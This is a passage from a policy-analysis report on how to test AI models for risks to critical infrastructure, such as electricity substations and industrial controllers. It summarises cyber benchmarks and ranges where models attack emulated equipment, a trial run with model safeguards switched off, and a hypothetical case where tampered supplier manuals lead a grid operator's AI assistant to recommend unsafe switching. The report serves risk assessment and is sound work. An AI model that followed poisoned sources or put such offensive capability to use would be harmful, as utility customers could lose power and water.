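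| Somebody physically damages substations | Disruption | People have to go to each site and risk arrest | Hardly |
| Control-room staff act on false readings | Corruption | Somebody has to know which false values experienced staff would believe | Possibly, but a test would need experienced staff |
| Wrong protection settings turn a small fault into a wide outage | Dysfunction | Engineers calculate the settings and colleagues check them | Only if the company gives this work to a model |

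For the control systems, the tester needs a target outcome. Kolasky's example of an intolerable outcome was 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. If each substation serves 5,000 customers, that means 20 substations would have to fail. Suppose a specialist needs three weeks to learn enough about each one, or 60 weeks in total. A model that could do the same work in two days per site would need 40 working days, or eight weeks. A test on a single substation would measure the model's skill but not this saving in labour, so the task should include several sites with different equipment.

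The length of the outage also depends on repairs. If the company has ten crews and each can restore a substation by hand in four hours, all 20 will be working again within eight hours, far short of 48. The developer can't learn how many crews a company has by testing a model, so it has to ask the utility, and may then decide that a shorter outage is the more realistic outcome to test for.

The task could then give the model access to a closed copy of five substations' control systems, connected to a simulation of the local grid. A small team would play the control room and try to restore supply. The threshold might be that a person with no industrial experience, working with the model, keeps at least half of the simulated customers disconnected for a set time in five out of ten attempts. Other people with the same background should try the task without the model to show what the model added.

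Gekker and colleagues say that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat, and leave experts little to argue about once the results are in. This threshold does well on measurement and agreement because the simulation counts the customers. Whether it corresponds closely to the threat is harder to establish, because that depends on how closely the copy resembles the equipment in real substations.

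The full exercise would be expensive, since every attempt needs people who know how to run a grid. A developer could start with a cheap automatic test of the same skill and use the full exercise only for models that pass it.

### Three roles of AI

In the worked example, an attacker uses the model as a tool. The model could also operate the function itself, or supply many functions at once. Each role has different limits to look for.

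An electricity company that lets a model calculate protection settings or recommend switching has made the model an operator of the function. The model may make a mistake or act against its instructions. In this case, customers depend on a human check to stop a bad setting from reaching the equipment. The tester should therefore find out who does that check and whether giving the work to a model weakens it. For example, an engineer who reviews ten settings a day can probably examine each one properly, but one who has to approve 500 probably can't.

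Most tests of AI agents measure whether the agent completes its task, but an agent can complete a task unsafely. *ADMITBench* (2026) is a framework for testing whether each action a language model recommends in industry is admissible under a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. Such a test can catch mistakes, but finding out whether a model would deliberately act against its instructions also requires an alignment evaluation.

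An attacker can also exploit a model that helps to operate a function. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals and notices from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time accepts it. The attacker need not use AI, so a test of how much a model helps attackers would miss this danger.

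A model becomes a shared supplier when organisations in many functions rely on it for their daily work. If it stops working, or an update makes it worse, they are all affected on the same day, as many organisations were by the CrowdStrike update. This can happen without an attack, even if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

### Why a shared supplier requires market data

Model tests are not enough for this role. Suppose ten electricity companies each rely on an AI model that is unavailable one day in 100. If each company has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, the chance that at least five companies lose their model on the same day is about one in 41 million. If all ten use the same supplier, the chance is one in 100. Each company loses its model equally often in both cases, and the models could have identical test scores.

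The direct loss to a function is roughly the share of its output that comes from organisations using the model, multiplied by the share of output those organisations would lose without it. If the companies that distribute 40% of a country's electricity use the model, and each would lose 5% of its output, the direct loss is 2%. The companies can estimate the 5% by practising without the model. If the concern is a faulty update, testing the model can help by measuring how often the faulty version gives bad advice. But the 40% has to come from sales records or surveys. An analyst can then enter the direct losses for all affected functions in the input-output model, as with a staff shortage.

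Even the 40% may be hard to find out. A developer knows its direct customers, but may not know who uses its model through another company's software. Thapa and colleagues also point to "shadow AI", which staff use without their employer's approval and which would therefore not appear in purchasing records. Companies that use different models may still share a cloud provider, a source of data or a channel for updates.

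A regulator that can require companies to report these links is better placed than a developer to assess this role. It would have to update the figures regularly, because the danger can grow as more organisations adopt a model, even if the model doesn't change.

### Other ways to assess the same risks

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident in a nuclear power station or spacecraft, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. Assessors start from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities and its knowledge of particular fields, and trace how these could harm society. Data on rare events are scarce, so they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude,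 and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

The tracing procedure works mainly in the opposite direction, from a failure back to a capability. An assessor working this way will not notice a new capability that threatens no function on the list, but one who starts from the model may never think of substations. Wisakanto and colleagues analyse paths in both directions, so a developer could combine the methods by using critical functions as the end points of the paths. Their method also estimates likelihood, which the tracing procedure does not. The estimate depends heavily on the assessors' judgement, but the assessors record their assumptions, so others can challenge specific ones.

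Thapa and colleagues take a broader view of AI in critical infrastructure. They group the risks into five "risk dynamics", which are recurring ways AI changes infrastructure security. The tracing procedure handles some of these much better than others.

| Risk dynamic | What it covers | Where the tracing procedure deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities for attackers and defenders | In the attacker's role, for attackers only |
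| Infiltration pathways | Compromise through data, models and suppliers | In the operator and shared supplier roles |
| Cross-system propagation | The spread of failures between systems | Mostly earlier, in the model of dependence |
| Control authority | Loss of effective control by people or technical safeguards | In the operator's role, through the search for a human check |
| Response capacity | The ability to detect, contain and recover from failures | Only if the test includes defenders and repairs |

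After tracing, a tester can use the five dynamics as a checklist to check for anything missing. They can't replace the procedure, because they come from a qualitative literature review and include no scores, tasks or thresholds.

The US government has tried to assess AI risks sector by sector. An executive order of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to do this, and they submitted 17 assessments. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) reports that all 17 assessments identified uses of AI and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. However, only one gave the likelihood of a risk, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm to measure the level of risk. Without that measure, the agencies could not properly match countermeasures to risks. Ten assessments did not link countermeasures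 to risks at all, and the other seven did so only in part.

The agencies blamed the short deadline, the speed of change and the lack of data. DHS also did not ask for likelihood in its template. DHS agreed to correct its guidance, but in February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected by 31 March 2027. DHS said that Executive Order 14239 had paused related work while the government reviewed its infrastructure policy.

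CISA's guidance for the assessments divided the risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. The first matches the attacker's role, and the other two fit the operator's role fairly well. A model that many sectors share has no category of its own, and an agency that examines one sector is unlikely to notice it. But CISA compared the sectors afterwards, and a shared model would be easiest to find in that comparison.

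Likelihood is hard to estimate because few AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure have occurred. The tracing procedure helps partly, since a test can measure how much easier a model makes an attack, but not how many people would attempt one.

### Tests that already concern a function

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where networked devices protect and control the electrical equipment. The model reads configuration files in 30 tasks, analyses recorded network traffic in another 30, and interacts with a live, emulated device in the other 21. Some of those 21 tasks require the model to change the device's state, and for these the evaluator checks the device itself instead of relying on the model's account.

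Keppler and colleagues also compared runs with and without specialised software tools for communicating with substation equipment.

| Model | All tasks, without tools | All tasks, with tools | Live tasks, without tools | Live tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 69.8% | 89.4% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 67.9% | 89.6% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
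| GPT-5 mini | 69.9% | 86.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 36.3% | 56.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The tools made the largest difference on the live tasks, which come closest to an attack. A developer who tested Qwen3.5 without them would have measured a success rate of about a quarter, but with them it succeeded more than four fifths of the time. Somebody only has to write such tools once, so a test for a capability threshold should include them. Keppler and colleagues also say that models did poorly on the live tasks with the greatest potential impact. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98.1%, unless weaker models and runs without tools account for most of the failures.

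Other evidence also suggests AI is good at analysing industrial data. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent's entry in an industrial security contest, where it solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams. Most of the contest involved investigating evidence such as network traffic and suspicious programs, a skill as useful to defenders as to attackers. The agent had some human help and used every available hint, and the company that makes the agent wrote the report.

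In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a physical effect. They connected four commercial industrial controllers to simulations of tanks and heating processes, and gave five models three attempts at each combination, for 240 runs in all. A run succeeded if the model put the simulated process into a harmful state and kept it there for 30 seconds. The models succeeded in 75 runs, or 31%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and the next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15.

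In 137 runs, a model made a change to the controller that was relevant to the process, but in 62 of these it did not achieve the final effect. A test that stopped at the change would have counted 137 successes instead of 75. A function-based test should measure the final effect, because customers lose water or power only if the process itself goes wrong.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long sequence of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, the average on the corporate range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for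 Claude Opus 4.6. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run reached step 22, equivalent to about six of the 14 hours that AISI estimates a human expert would need for the whole attack. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past three.

Those industrial scores were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an update from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the industrial range, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, and the corporate range in six of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, a developer who had decided from the February scores that industrial systems needed no further testing would have been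 wrong within three months.

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes one of them, a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models solved it in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using them with safeguards on might get much less help.

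### From a score to a blackout

Range scores leave out much of what happens between a successful intrusion and the loss of a function, so completing a range in three out of ten attempts doesn't mean a model has a 30% chance of causing a blackout.

Neither CritBench nor PLCBench covers the full physical consequences of an attack. CritBench emulates its devices in software and includes no electricity grid, so it can't show whether anyone would lose power when a model opens a circuit breaker. PLCBench simulates a physical process, but not damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant. In October 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory. According to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), the models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one test they took just over 16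 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the industrial controls. This is strong evidence that models can affect machinery. To estimate how many customers would lose supply, a tester would still need a model of the grid and the utility's repair times.

Most of the tests also lack live defenders. AISI says that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. A noisy attack could therefore succeed even if alert control room staff would have stopped it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models in environments with active defenders, and AISI said in May that it was adding active defences. In PLCBench, models disturbed the process for at least five seconds in 115 runs, and in 75 of these they went on to hold the final state for 30 seconds. A defender who responded quickly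 might have stopped some of those 75, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

Plant-specific knowledge is harder to account for. Two substations that follow the same standard may have different equipment, settings and backup arrangements, so a model that succeeds on a standard copy may fail at a real site. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models more detailed readings of the process, the success rate among runs that had already made a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%.

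An attacker who works for the utility could have years of plant records, while an outsider might start with almost nothing. A developer can run the same task with and without the records and report both scores. If the model succeeds only with the records, the utility can reduce the risk by controlling who sees them, but if it also succeeds without them, keeping them secret will give little protection.

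## Finding functions that have no clear owner

A function owner is a body with the duty, knowledge and means to act when a function is at risk. For example, if a utility learns that an AI model could use the utility's plant records to cause a blackout, it can restrict access to those records. Some functions have no owner, so a tester who finds a danger to one may have nobody to tell.

### Three questions about ownership

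The "owner" of a function may mean the organization that operates it, the public body that is accountable for it, or whoever would act on a worrying test result. These are often different. Local utilities supply most American drinking water, and the Environmental Protection Agency is the federal agency responsible for the sector. But if an AI developer found that its model could disable a common type of treatment controller, the controller's manufacturer might be the only one able to fix it.

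A public body may also have powers that it doesn't use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law that created DHS let the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulate pipeline operators, but for many years the TSA preferred voluntary cooperation. It issued binding directives on cybersecurity after the Colonial Pipeline attack. An organisation chart from 2020, before the attack, would have shown the TSA as the owner of pipeline security, but not that it relied on voluntary cooperation.

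The following audit, which is a proposal rather than an established method, treats the three questions separately. A tester could run it on any list of functions.

1. Name the operators, and count how many organisations together provide half of the function's output.
2. Find the law or directive that makes a public body responsible for the function, and note any part of the function that it leaves out.
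3. Write a one-page mock test result, invented but realistic. Send it to the operators and the public body, labelled as an exercise, and ask who would read it and what they could do within 30 days.
4. Record whether any one body has the duty, the knowledge and the means to act, or has only some of them.
5. Date the answers and repeat the audit every year, because governments move duties around.

The mock result is the most useful step, since it would have exposed the difference between the TSA's powers and what it did in practice. The audit also takes relatively little work. Asking the three questions about all 55 National Critical Functions requires 165 answers, compared with 2,970 coefficients for a full model of dependence.

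### Four candidates

The table applies the audit to four functions, using public evidence instead of mock results. The public bodies are American except where stated.

| Function | Who operates it | Which public body answers for it | Who would act on a test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of widely used open-source software | Volunteers, foundations and some company staff | DHS in part, as lead agency for information technology | A federal clearinghouse for flaws in code; nobody obvious for other dangers |
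| Proof of identity and authenticity of documents | Government offices issue documents; banks, employers and others check them | Several, each for its own documents | Banks and their regulators, in part |
| The public's access to reliable information | News organisations, online platforms and public agencies | None for the whole function | Individual platforms, if they choose |
| AI model services on which other functions rely | AI companies and cloud providers | None for the whole function; financial regulators in the UK and EU for some suppliers | The AI companies; the National Security Agency for cyber abilities |

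Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. Banks, hospitals and power companies all run it, but volunteers may maintain even widely used tools. In 2024 an engineer named Andres Freund, while working on something else, happened to notice that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the tool's overstretched maintainer, gained the right to publish new versions, and then hidden in them a way to break into computers that installed them.

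A tester who finds a flaw in such a tool can now send it to a federal clearinghouse. In June 2026 the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate patches. The White House (2026) announced in July that the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, was already taking in flaws, and The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* confirms that open-source providers are taking part.

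Maintainers still have to repair the flaws Gold Eagle finds, however. The order has officials look for grants for people who develop AI to detect flaws, but it includes no support for maintainers. Better detection without more maintainers may only lengthen the queue of unrepaired flaws. The clearinghouse also has no obvious use for a finding that a model could do what Jia Tan did, because that attack began with winning a maintainer's trust and needed no existing flaw in the code.

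A function can be on CISA's list and still have no clear owner. The list includes "provide identity management and associated trust support services", but none of the 16 federal sectors is devoted to proof of identity. States issue birth certificates and driving licences, the State Department issues passports, and banks, employers and landlords decide whether to accept them. Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to fake the faces and voices of senior colleagues. Nobody had forged a passport or broken into Arup's computers, so the offices that issue documents and the firm's security staff could each say they had done their job.

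Executive Order 14409 makes identity-document fraud a priority for prosecutors, but only when somebody uses AI to break into a computer or to commit another crime during the break-in. Forging a passport with AI and using it to open a bank account would still be a crime, but would fall outside that priority. Banks must report suspected fraud to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, which in 2024 asked them to label cases that involve faked images or voices. Employers and landlords check many of the same documents but have no such duty.

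The United States has deliberately left the public's access to reliable information without an owner. Executive Order 14239, issued in March 2025, excluded "misinformation" and "cognitive infrastructure" from its infrastructure review and sent both to a separate process under an earlier order on free speech and censorship. A serious argument for this is that an agency that decides which information is reliable could use that power to suppress criticism. The European Union has gone further towards creating an owner. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, and the European Commission supervises them. A tester should record whether a gap is deliberate, because pointing out a deliberate gap is unlikely to get it filled.

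Splitting this function also helps. In the United States, warning people in an emergency has an owner, because the federal government runs an alert system that state governors can use, but nobody owns the task of finding out whether a recording of a candidate is genuine.

AI model services are the newest of the four. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). High-materiality systems are roughly those that matter most to a firm. The figure shows that firms rely heavily on outside suppliers, but it doesn't measure how many firms share the same supplier.

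Supply could also stop for political reasons. MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee, citing recent American restrictions on advanced models, warned that even an ally could cut Britain off.

American developers can go to the government about a model's ability to attack computers. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process for measuring that ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. These arrangements are voluntary and don't cover what happens to a hospital or a bank when a model it relies on stops working.

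Both governments have considered going further. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a possible body modelled on the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, but in July it was unclear what the body would assess or who would pay for it. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

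### How the gaps arise

Many gaps come from how governments divide the work. Each of the 16 American sectors has a lead agency and, until 2025, had its own council of companies advising the government. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, argues that this structure kept the sectors separate. A flaw at one cloud provider can harm hospitals, pipelines and banks at once, but no council was responsible for all of them.

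In February 2023, GAO reported that lead agency officials for most of the sectors wanted more guidance and better coordination from CISA to help them carry out their legal duties. GAO recommended that CISA set a timetable for this work. CISA now expects to have acted on the recommendation by the end of March 2027, more than four years after GAO's report.

Private operators see only their own part of a function. The Congressional Research Service explains that in the American system they are responsible for the risk to their own assets. A failure elsewhere may surprise them. On the coldest day of January 2019, which was also the coldest of the year, a fire at a gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the whole distribution system. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers temporarily shut their factories. The gas company's own investigation found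 that it had maintained the equipment properly. Similarly, a hospital could know all about its own contract with Change Healthcare without knowing how many other hospitals depended on it.

Operators may also expect somebody else to pay. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study in which many of them believed that the government would, or should, cover the costs to the rest of society if terrorists attacked their facilities.

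A function can also lose its owner when governments transfer duties. Executive Order 14239 treats preparedness as a job best done by states, local governments and even individuals. Under the White House strategy of June 2026, the federal government keeps some tasks, such as sharing information about threats, but otherwise steps in mainly when a disruption is too large for states and communities. A test result arrives before anything has failed, when it is hard to show that the problem is too large for a state. The policy also suits local problems such as a flooded road better than shared software such as XZ Utils, which no state has more reason than the others to pay to maintain.

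Companies and federal agencies went more than a year without the forum where they had discussed such problems. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had let them meet in private since 2006, exempt from the usual open-meeting rules. DHS abolished it on 13 March 2025, along with several advisory bodies, including an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Smart Cities Dive reports that the decision frustrated and alarmed infrastructure operators. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until its legal protection returned, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute.

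The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on 1 July 2026. It adds regional councils and councils for problems that cross sectors, which could suit all four functions in the table. Industries used to choose their own representatives, but the director of CISA now approves every member. FDD's analysts think this could let CISA convene people faster, but warn that companies will share sensitive information only if they trust the selection. The new approval process might also help functions with no organised industry, since the volunteers who maintain a small tool have no trade association to represent them. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) makes clear that the framework is only advisory, so its councils can supply knowledge but can't order anybody to act.

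### How finance acquired an owner

Banks have come to rely on a few technology companies that financial regulators did not supervise. Although each bank was responsible for its own contracts, nobody was responsible for the risk of one supplier failing all the banks at once. The European Union and the United Kingdom have now given regulators that responsibility.

In November 2025, the three European financial authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as reported in Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). They acted under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the procedure. The authorities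 collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed how much the financial system depended on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it. They gave the suppliers they judged critical a chance to respond before making the designations final.

Britain took longer. Parliament created the powers in 2023 and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had still designated no suppliers, which a parliamentary committee criticised. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together. Wraight's *Treasury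 designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added those five in November.

The British regulators now have a duty and some means of carrying it out. They can enforce resilience rules, and suppliers must send them a self-assessment every year, as Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) explains. They should learn more from 18 March 2027, when new rules will require firms to report incidents and their use of outside suppliers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports a consultation on how to pay for the supervision, which runs until 19 January 2027.

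This ownership is narrow because the regulators oversee only the services that these companies provide to British financial firms, so a hospital that uses the same cloud provider benefits only indirectly. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee, as saying there "may come a time" when the government has to consider designating specific AI firms. However, the Treasury expects to designate only a few suppliers.

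A function's owner may also not test for risks from AI. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee found that the Bank of England and the FCA ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The European method would be hard to apply to some of the other candidates. It starts from registers of contracts, and a bank that downloads a free tool has no contract with the volunteers who maintain it. It suits AI model services much better, because firms usually pay for them.

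### What a missing owner does to testing

If a function has no owner, nobody may be collecting the incident data a tester needs to find out what limits attackers now. Even for functions with lead agencies, the United States has been slow to require reports. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents. DHS proposed detailed rules in April 2024, but a Federal Register notice shows it was still inviting comments on them in early 2026. In open-source software, the public knows about Jia Tan because one engineer investigated a slow login, so it has no way to estimate how many similar attempts have succeeded.

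A realistic test environment is also harder to build, though how much harder depends on the function. A tester can copy a whole open-source project in minutes because the code is public, but would need experienced maintainers to take part in their usual role. Banks keep their identity checks secret because publishing them would help forgers, and a tester who has to invent a set of checks can't tell whether they are easier to fool than real ones. For reliable information, a realistic test would have to involve the public, and nobody should try to deceive real voters to see whether a model can do it. AI model services are the easiest case, because a developer can switch off its model for a customer who has agreed to practise without it.

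The remaining problem is what to do with a bad result. A developer that finds its model can fool most remote identity checks could warn a few large banks but would miss thousands of other organisations that use similar checks. Publishing the finding would reach them all, but it would also reach forgers, who might act on it faster.

### Should functions without owners rank lower or higher?

A developer that can afford only one more test could reasonably choose a function with an owner or one without. The argument for choosing one with an owner is that a test is worth its cost only if somebody acts on the result. The argument for choosing one without is that regulators, utilities and other developers are already looking at functions with owners, so one more test there will add little.

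The disagreement is largely about two probabilities: that the test finds something nobody else would have found, and that somebody then acts on it. Suppose two functions would cause equal harm if they failed, but only one has an owner. If the probabilities are 5% and 80% for the function with an owner, testing it has a 4% chance of doing some good. If they are 50% and 10% for the other function, the chance is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cases for the two views can be almost equally strong, and that a modest change in either estimate would decide between them.

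Ranking unowned functions lower is justified only if the developer can't do much alone and no owner will appear in time. Banks relied heavily on cloud providers for years before any financial regulator supervised those providers directly. This counts against the argument that societies usually appoint owners for the functions that matter most, and that a missing owner therefore suggests limited harm.

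The case for ranking unowned functions higher depends on nobody else testing them, which is hard to check when governments classify their work and companies keep theirs private. It also depends on somebody acting on the results. The best hope may be that a worrying result persuades a government to give the function an owner, but the TSA issued binding rules for pipelines after a real attack, and the British designations took three years and repeated pressure from Parliament.

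Whether a missing owner should lower a function's ranking depends on the model's role. If an attacker could use the model as a tool, a missing owner is a poor reason to rank the function lower, because the developer can add safeguards or delay the release without anyone's permission. In the example, if that raised the chance of action from 10% to 60%, the test's chance of doing some good would rise from 5% to 30%. If the danger is that many organisations rely on the same model, the developer can't make a hospital keep a backup, and it has a commercial reason not to suggest that customers rely on the model less. The tester should then find somebody able to act on the result before paying for the test.

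## Scoring the candidates and choosing what to test

Tracing failures back to capabilities can easily produce more candidate tests than a developer can run. A tester needs a common scale to choose between a test for attacks on substations and one for fraud in payment systems. CISA has published a design that could provide this scale, but nobody has published a version that covers AI capabilities, so the worked examples below use invented numbers.

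### CISA's chain of matrices

Reinhardt and colleagues took the design for CISA's risk tool from nuclear safety, where engineers multiply a list of possible first events by a series of tables to work out how an accident would unfold. CISA's chain has one list and three tables, or matrices:

- The threat vector, φ, gives the probability of each kind of starting event, such as a cyberattack or a storm.
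- The matrix T gives the probability that each event compromises particular systems.
- The matrix V gives the probability that each compromise disrupts a function.
- The matrix C gives the probability that each disruption leads, through cascades, to a particular consequence.

Multiplying φ × T × V × C gives the probability of each consequence. Every row of a matrix adds up to 1, so "nothing happens" has to be one of the outcomes.

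Reinhardt and colleagues call the lists that pass from one matrix to the next "pinch points". An analyst who knows the probability of each disruption can calculate the consequences without knowing what caused the disruption. AI testers can therefore work on T and V while infrastructure specialists work on C. An analyst can also search a pinch point for the disruptions with the worst consequences and work back from those, as function-based testing does.

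Pinch points keep the number of scenarios manageable, but they discard information about what caused each failure. A blackout caused by a storm and one caused by an intruder would both count as "blackout", even though repair crews may have to remove the intruder before restoring power. Reinhardt and colleagues accept that this distorts the assessment but consider it a necessary compromise. The chain was also largely a plan when they described it in 2022. The tool focused on consequences, and CISA still had to add data on vulnerability and likelihood.

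### Entering an AI capability

Reinhardt and colleagues suggest replacing V with an altered matrix, V′, to see how a new technology would change the result. They had in mind technologies that reduce risk, but the arithmetic is the same for technologies that increase it.

An AI model that could supply the plant-specific knowledge an intruder needs to cut off customers would change only the third row of this table.

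| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attacks the electricity companies this year | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An attack reaches the control systems | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An intruder in the control systems cuts off customers | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All three happen | 0.006 | 0.024 |

The capability adds 0.018 to the annual probability of an outage. If an outage removes 1% of the year's electricity, or between three and four days' supply, the marginal loss is 0.018 × 0.01, or 0.00018.

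Changing one matrix may understate the effect, because the same model could also attract more attackers or help them get in. If it also doubled the chance of an attack to 0.40, the probability of an outage would rise to 0.048, more than twice the increase from changing the matrix alone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to AI's effect, but none accounted for most of it.

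### A simpler score

Filling in three matrices for 55 functions would take far more data than anyone has published. A tester can shorten the chain by combining everything up to the disruption into the marginal loss, and using the dependence weight in place of C. The score of a capability is then:

Score = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ

Here mᵢ is the marginal loss in function i and wᵢ is that function's dependence weight. The tester can add the terms because the input-output model is linear. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* includes an extra matrix that converts one outside event into a direct loss for each function it affects, which is useful for a capability that harms several functions at once.

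Suppose capability A helps attackers disconnect substations, B helps criminals corrupt payment records, and C helps attackers disable telephone networks. The table uses the weights from the earlier four-function example. The marginal losses are much larger than realistic ones to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Capability | Function | Marginal loss | Dependence weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
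| A | Electricity | 0.03 | 2.83 | 0.085 |
| B | Payments | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 |
| C | Communications | 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.068 |

B causes by far the largest direct loss, but A comes first once the score includes the effects on other functions.

A's lead is fragile. If telephone companies install enough backup power to cut their dependence on electricity from 0.5 to 0.25, the weights of electricity and communications both fall and B leads again. A cut to about 0.43 would put A and B level, and few experts could estimate such a coefficient precisely enough to tell 0.43 from 0.5.

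The weights also treat losses in all functions equally. Someone who thinks payments matter half as much as the other three functions can halve the value of each loss of payments, including losses caused by a cascade.

| Capability | Original score | With backup power | Payments count half | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
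| C | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.054 |

If payments count half, B comes last with or without the backup power. In this example, a value judgement about payments settles the order more firmly than better engineering data would. A tester should therefore state such judgements openly, including the judgement that all functions count equally.

Some evidence suggests that dependence weights are only a rough guide to the effects of a shock. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) models day by day how pandemic shocks spread through 55 British industries. The paper tested whether output multipliers, which closely resemble dependence weights, could predict the effects of a shock in its model, and found them "only mildly useful". An industry's distance from the final consumer was a better predictor of how much it amplified a shock. Scores as close as 0.085 and 0.080 are therefore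 best treated as a tie.

### Where a pandemic would rank

An epidemic that keeps staff at home harms every function directly. A biological capability that caused a marginal loss of 0.05 in each of the four functions would score 0.355, the same as the staff shortage in the earlier example and more than four times as much as A. It would still score higher than A if its marginal loss in each function were 0.013, less than half of A's loss in electricity.

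More realistic probabilities also support prioritising biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers two AI capabilities: enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helping to plan an attack. It estimates that, without further safeguards, these would raise the annual probability of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group from 0.15% to 1.0%.

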